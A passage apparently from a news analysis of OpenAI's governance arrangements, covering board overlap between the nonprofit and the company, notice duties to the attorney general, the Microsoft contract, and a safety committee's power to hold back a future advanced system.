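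The protection still relies heavily on the nonprofit's directors. Nine of the 11 also sit on the company's board, so most of the people supervising the company help to run it. The other two are the minimum, because OpenAI promised that within a year at least one director besides Kolter would serve only on the nonprofit's board. The directors could also give up the special shares and, with them, control of the company. They would have to tell the attorney general 21 days beforehand, which is more notice than the public got before either change to the AGI clause, but the memorandum gives the attorney general no explicit veto.

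The duty to give notice covers changes to the company's control, its mission, the nonprofit's special shares and the location of its headquarters, but not changes to the contract with Microsoft. This provision therefore did not require OpenAI to tell the attorney general about the April 2026 amendment, and it would not require notice of similar changes in the future.

Microsoft did not sign the memorandum either. If its licence covers unreleased models, the committee could stop Microsoft from selling one only if a term in the Microsoft contract, such as the October guardrails, allowed it.

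If OpenAI builds a system in 2028 that does most paid work better than people, the committee can hold it back for as long as it considers the system unsafe. Once the committee is satisfied, OpenAI can sell the system on any cloud, and Microsoft can put it into Copilot through 2032. The nonprofit could still replace the company's directors to keep the system off the market, but it has no published right to withhold AGI from Microsoft in particular.
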